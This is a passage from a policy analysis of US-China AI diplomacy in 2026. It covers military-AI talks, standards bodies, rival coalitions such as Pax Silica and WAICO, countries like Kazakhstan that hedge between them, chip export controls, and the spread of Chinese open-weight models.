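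Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the written and spoken records differ most for this meeting. In China's written account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. The account mentions no agreement on military AI.

Bessent described an agreement on television the next day. The Reuters story *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that the leaders agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI. In the same interview he also gave a narrower version, that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. The first version would rule out a drone that picks its own targets, while the second might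 allow it as long as a person had ordered the campaign. Voice of America noted that the agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks, so for now it rests on an American official's account of a conversation. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

### Standards, scientists and military AI

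Technical cooperation has been steadier than diplomacy. Chinese and American experts both take part in a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) that writes international standards for AI. An American body, ANSI, runs the committee's secretariat. The committee first met in Beijing in 2018, and its chair at the time worked for the Chinese company Huawei. Firms in either country can seek certification under the same standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, which is a useful form of interoperability. But participants in the July forum thought the two countries might split over standards for AI agents, newer systems that carry out tasks on their own.

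Scientists also meet outside government. Since October 2023, the International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together senior Chinese and Western researchers, including Bengio and Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University. In Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on several red lines, including that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. The red lines are not binding, but they suggest that specialists on both sides fear some of the same failures.

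In February 2025 China gained a rough counterpart to the Western AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association. It links existing universities and laboratories and seems to exist mainly to represent China in discussions abroad. It does not belong to the ten-member network of institutes, but Chinese and international approaches still share some ideas. The international AI safety reports sort risks into misuse, malfunction and systemic risk, and participants in the July forum noted that the same categories appear in Chinese AI law. In Geneva that month, a Chinese government research academy also invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods for testing models.

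The United States and China have agreed less on military AI. Both endorsed the call to action at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in The Hague in 2023, but China did not join the US-sponsored Political Declaration on military AI launched there. At the next REAIM summit, in Seoul in 2024, the United States signed the text but China did not. Neither country signed at the third summit, in Spain in February 2026.

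### Britain and the search for a wider agreement

Two attempts at broader agreement followed in November 2026. In one, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The Next Web reported that they promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Neither the United States nor China signed, so the Paris Call is for now another small coalition, though one that neither power leads.

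On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced that Britain would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact". According to the Prime Minister's Office, the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 is a sensible forum because the United States and China are both members. The compact is still a proposal, and nobody has published a text.

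Britain's record is hard to fit into a division between two blocs. It invited China to Bletchley, sided with the United States in Paris, and coordinates a network of safety institutes that excludes China. It now wants the United States and China in one agreement. Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, so Britain could be left waiting for two governments that have not yet settled how an alert system would work.

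### How much attendance shows

None of the summit declarations, UN resolutions or bilateral statements described here is binding. Two governments can also belong to the same institution while leading opposing blocs, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the UN throughout the Cold War.

*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) sharpens this objection by dividing AI governance into two domains. Commercial AI falls under overlapping institutions and rules, such as standards bodies and the EU AI Act, which fit the idea of a regime complex reasonably well. Strategic AI, the kind that matters for military power, develops on two sides, through programmes such as NATO's and China's. If this is right, the overlap is real but limited to the less dangerous part of the field. Events in 2026 partly support this view. The US and China kept chips out of the September talks, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile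 truce* (2026) listed new US curbs on AI chips as a threat to the détente after Shenzhen.

The objection is right that three years of meetings have produced a lot of common vocabulary and very little that would stop either government from doing what it wanted. But it is a weaker argument for blocs, because the Pax Silica Declaration is non-binding too. Anyone who dismisses the shared forums on that ground also has to discount much of the evidence for a US-led bloc. Governments also act as if signing these texts had some consequence. China declined to sign in Seoul, and the United States declined to sign in Paris and voted against a panel that does not even make recommendations.

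The division between commercial and strategic AI is not clear-cut either. The clearest written agreement between the United States and China concerns control over nuclear weapons, a highly strategic subject. An incident channel, if it works, would also deal with dangerous failures.

Participants in the July forum doubted that the UN General Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China first cooperated on something specific. They suggested that the two countries work together on responding to incidents involving open-weight models, or on reporting systemic risks in the financial sector. Either would be a harder test than another declaration, because both governments would have to share information they might prefer to keep.

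## Can countries and technology be divided between two sides?

If two blocs are forming, few countries should belong to both the US-led and China-led coalitions, and those that do should be penalized for it. Countries should also be unable to combine American and Chinese technology. The evidence so far is mixed. Only one country belongs to both coalitions, as we would expect from a split, but it has suffered no known penalty, and several countries run Chinese models while buying American chips.

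### The membership lists

ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) reports that Pax Silica began with seven signatories in December 2025 and had 25 by August 2026, and that 35 countries had by then signed the separate AI Opportunity Statement.

| Lists compared | Date of each list | Countries on both |
|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica (25) and WAICO (38) | October 2026 for both | One: Kazakhstan |
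| AI Opportunity Statement (35) and WAICO (38) | June 2026 and August 2026 | At least one: Kazakhstan |

The first count comes from Assel Bitabar's RUSI commentary of 22 October, *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*. Newsfile's *Kazakhstan Joins Pax Silica and AI Opportunity Partnership* (2026) reports that Kazakhstan also signed the AI Opportunity Statement, so it is on all three lists. Countries can sign the statement without being full members of Pax Silica. Estonia signed it but is only an observer in the coalition, and Bahrain signed it without joining.

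Only one country belongs to both WAICO and Pax Silica, but the timing complicates using this as evidence for blocs. At least 37 of WAICO's 38 members had signed by 31 July, two weeks before Reuters reported on the State Department's draft letter, so the letter cannot explain why the lists were already separate. Different interests explain much of the separation. At least 13 WAICO members are African, while none of the first 25 Pax Silica signatories is.

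Changes since August are therefore more informative. WAICO still had 38 members in early November, while Pax Silica had gained two. The pause in WAICO's growth could be due to American pressure, or to a lull after countries rushed to sign as founders.

### Kazakhstan's double membership

Kazakhstan's AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington in June 2026. Three weeks later, Kazakhstan signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai. The next day, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev sat beside Xi Jinping at the World AI Conference and spoke second, ahead of the UN Secretary-General. Tokayev has also offered to host WAICO's first meeting in Astana, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan's Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026). All this looks like the substantive engagement that the State Department has ruled out.

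Kazakhstan has practical reasons to work with both sides. According to RUSI's commentary, the country's two national supercomputers run on Nvidia H200 chips, and the first started late because Kazakhstan had to wait for an American export licence. The government has since signed framework agreements with Firebird, an American data-centre developer, for a site in the coal-mining city of Ekibastuz, with plans for 100,000 advanced chips and $10 billion of investment. China supplies parts of several other layers of the AI stack, and local officials say Chinese direct investment reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025. Kazakhstan also hopes to use WAICO to influence the standards it will have to follow.

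No American penalty is publicly known. On 2 October, seven weeks after the Reuters report, Kazakhstan's national telecoms company signed an initial agreement with a Firebird company to build a data centre. Kazakhstan was still on the Pax Silica list in November.

This doesn't settle the matter, because Washington could punish Kazakhstan without expelling it. Kazakhstan would lose little from expulsion for now, since Pax Silica has produced few tangible results, as ORF America's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* acknowledges. Chip licences matter far more, and officials could delay them without outsiders being able to tell whether the delay was a punishment or a backlog.

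Kazakhstan also has unusual leverage. It mined about 40% of the world's uranium in 2025, and its uranium made up 28% of deliveries to American reactor operators, second only to Canada's, according to The Times of Central Asia. Its case shows that a country Washington needs can belong to both coalitions for at least several months, though Laos or Togo could not count on Washington to be as patient with them.

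### Singapore and the European Union

Singapore was a founding signatory of Pax Silica, and its digital ministry, MDDI (2025), noted at the time that the declaration was non-binding. Asia Society's *ASEAN Hedges with Pax Silica* describes signing as a way for Singapore, without giving up much, to stay in favour with both the United States, its security partner, and China, its larger economic partner.

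Countries may now find it harder to avoid choosing a side. In a September 2026 commentary for Caixin Global, the economist Alicia García-Herrero wrote that the Trump administration assured Singapore in May that it would not have to choose between the United States and China, then sent it a letter in August telling it to choose. The second claim is doubtful, since nobody has confirmed that the State Department sent its draft letter. But whether or not it did, the department's public statement in October is hard to reconcile with the assurance in May.

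AsiaOne's *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026) reports that Singapore says it is considering joining WAICO. Singapore would be a better test of Washington's rule than Kazakhstan. If it joined, Washington would have to remove a founding member that hosts American forces and much of the region's cloud computing, or allow an exception. If Singapore quietly drops the idea, the rule will have worked without being enforced.

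The EU, by contrast, shows no sign of wanting to join WAICO and is hedging mainly against dependence on the United States. Yurieva's *Who moves next in the global AI race?* reports that the European Commission signed the Pax Silica Declaration on 25 June 2026, after the EU had resolved internal disagreements with France. Weeks earlier, the Commission had adopted a package on technological sovereignty, including a second Chips Act, and it presented the package and the declaration as compatible.

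So far, joining Pax Silica, the American coalition, has not required countries to adopt American rules. The EU delayed the AI Act's high-risk obligations, but Tanner and colleagues note that the act's transparency rules took effect on 2 August, five weeks after the EU joined. Yurieva thinks the EU will most likely stay in the coalition while continuing its own regulation and investment, though she leaves open how the other partners will view this.

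García-Herrero is more critical, arguing that Europe gets almost nothing in return for handing Washington the leverage that the Dutch company ASML provides. ASML makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and neither side can do without them. Investment also suggests that European autonomy is some way off. By Yurieva's figures, private equity and venture capital firms based in the EU put $6.8 billion into local AI companies in 2025 and $6.2 billion into American ones.

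### The Gulf, India, Brazil and Africa

Other governments have usually joined one coalition and kept a connection to the other side by different means.

| Country | Pax Silica | WAICO | Connection across the divide |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Member | No | Belongs to BRICS with China |
| India | Member | No | Belongs to BRICS with China |
| Brazil | No | Founder | Belongs to GPAI with Western democracies |
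| Indonesia | No | Founder | Says it should be able to belong to both |

In the Gulf, Qatar and the UAE have both joined Pax Silica. Saudi Arabia is combining US and Chinese technology at the company level. In September its AI company Humain launched a platform built on a Chinese open model, and the kingdom also has a deal with Nvidia for advanced chips.

India signed the Pax Silica Declaration during its AI summit in New Delhi. Open Magazine's *India Joins Pax Silica Declaration at Global AI Impact Summit* quotes the American ambassador on technology controlled by "free nations". But India has not left the forums it shares with China.

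BRICS spans the two sides more than any other group. At least five of its members (Brazil, Russia, China, Iran and Indonesia) have signed the WAICO agreement, and two, India and the UAE, are in Pax Silica. BRICS works by consensus, so India and the UAE both accepted its statement on AI, which scored the same as WAICO on Guey and colleagues' index. A government can evidently support China's preferred language on sovereignty and development and still join an American supply chain.

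The African Union has not joined either coalition as a body, but China is offering the union's members more than the United States is. Xi promised 5,000 AI research projects over five years, along with training and cooperation centres, for developing countries including those of the African Union, the Arab League and BRICS, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. There is little sign that African governments have had an American offer, so those that sign with China are mostly not turning one down.

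### When hedging works

Hedging means keeping ties with both the United States and China to avoid depending on either. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) explains how hedging can give countries influence. It describes "technological swing states," which have real technical and political capacity but cannot impose rules on others. They gain influence by being useful to both powers while remaining free to lean either way.

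South Korea is the clearest example of a country that is hard to place on one side. It makes more than 60% of the world's memory chips, and in 2024 more than half of its semiconductor exports went to China. When the United States restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China in 2022, South Korea obtained waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their Chinese factories. Both the United States and China had to consider that pressure could backfire, since too much American pressure might push South Korea towards China, and Chinese pressure might make it comply with American controls more quickly. South Korea also had reason to wait, because a chip factory costs billions and is hard to move once the rules change.

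The same example shows how hedging fails. American officials could revoke the waivers at their discretion, and by mid-2025 the Trump administration was signalling that it might. A country loses influence when one power can withdraw something the country needs and the other power cannot replace it. It also loses influence if its contribution becomes easy to find elsewhere, or if one power sets a deadline that it is prepared to enforce.

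Tran studied only South Korea, Singapore and India, and calls the work an initial exploration. All three are capable countries that have hedged with some success, so comparing them cannot show how often hedging fails. These model swing states hedge in trade, standards and diplomacy. But on formal membership, where Washington is now asking for exclusivity, they have so far taken the US side by joining Pax Silica and staying out of WAICO.

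### Export controls and the division of hardware

García-Herrero argues that a layer of the AI stack can split if a single actor can control it. Advanced chips, the machines that print them and high-bandwidth memory all come from a handful of firms, and officials can count them and stop them at a border, but nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. The internet's underlying network has held together despite national firewalls and rules on where companies keep data, because a network is worth more the further it reaches. AI does not have to follow that pattern.

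Export controls are the main tool for dividing the hardware. The US Commerce Department lists goods by technical specifications, such as a chip's processing performance, and companies need a licence to send them to certain countries. Depending on the destination, officials may approve the licence, refuse it or attach conditions. In October 2022 the department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them, and it tightened the rules a year later.

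Since then, Washington has also loosened some of its chip export controls. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue, but the deal excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips. In 2026 Washington relaxed chip curbs on the UAE after the country supported it in the Iran conflict, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported. The controls seem to follow trade talks and wars at least as closely as coalition membership.

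García-Herrero is right that hardware can be divided. China has an incentive to build a complete chip industry of its own, and it has made progress. LineShine, the world's fastest supercomputer, uses only Chinese chips. She expects the division to deepen if China also masters advanced lithography, because the United States will have lost its means of control and China will no longer have a reason to buy from abroad.

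A split into two camps requires two suppliers, but most countries can still get the best chips from only one. China has far less computing power than the United States and probably has few chips to spare for export. Kazakhstan helped found China's organisation, yet its new site is due to receive Blackwell and Rubin chips, the generations that Trump kept from China. For now, US export controls separate China from other countries more than they separate China's partners from America's.

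### Chinese models outside China

The argument that software will not split is that open-weight models such as Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek and Moonshot's Kimi would be hard to ban. García-Herrero argues that a government enforcing a ban would have to police every company and programmer. It would also have to detect distillation, the training of a cheaper model on a stronger one's answers, which leaves almost no trace.

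Chinese models have spread. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) found that they made up about 17% of downloads from Hugging Face, the main public library of models, in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American companies' models. Downloads are a rough measure of use, because an automated system may download the same model thousands of times, while a copy that serves a million people counts once. The figure also predates Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. But not all countries near China build on Chinese models. Kazakhstan's two flagship Kazakh-language models use weights published by the American company Meta.

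García-Herrero's point about policing every developer is correct, but a government that wanted to close most of the market to Chinese models might only need to police the largest operators. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even stored compactly, at half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, so just loading the model would fill the memory of about ten H200 chips. The weights are free, but the hardware to run them at scale is subject to export controls. Washington could make a licence for a large data centre conditional on keeping Chinese models off it. Small models on ordinary computers would escape such a rule, but a national cloud provider with billions invested in American chips would probably obey it.

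### Could the software layer close?

The United States has already shown that it can cut off access to its own best models. In June 2026 it placed a hold on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without warning, as Asia Society recounts, though it later reversed the decision. These closed models run on servers the company controls, so access can end overnight.

The episode probably gave partners a stronger reason to keep an open-weight model in reserve. Many of those models are Chinese, so Washington gave its own coalition a reason to depend more on China, which Pax Silica is meant to exclude.

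Beijing could close its side too. There are reports that it may restrict foreign access to Chinese models, although in public it still presents openness as its main difference from the United States. A restriction could not affect weights that companies have already published, but it could stop the next release. Because models age quickly, a company that built its products on Qwen or Kimi could keep using its copy indefinitely but would be well behind competitors with newer models within a year or so. García-Herrero's argument that nobody can recall weights is sound for existing models, but it gives much less assurance to a country that has come to rely on free upgrades, because Beijing could end them.

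### Using a model and accepting its rules

A country's choice of models is also weak evidence of whose rules it follows. Humain can run a Chinese model without adopting Chinese law on chatbot content. Some of the developer's choices are built into the weights, such as limits on discussing subjects that are sensitive in Beijing, but a user can change much of this by retraining an open model. Similarly, American companies that sell AI in Europe have to follow the EU's AI Act, which the US government dislikes.

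Kazakhstan, for all its American chips and Chinese investment, has its own AI law, which took effect in January 2026.

The technology a country uses can still influence its rules over time. If most of its engineers learn on one company's tools, the country's regulators may find it easier to adopt the tests and technical standards that those tools already meet. The American export programme is partly designed to have this effect, since it exports standards along with chips and models. China's training programmes could have a similar effect.
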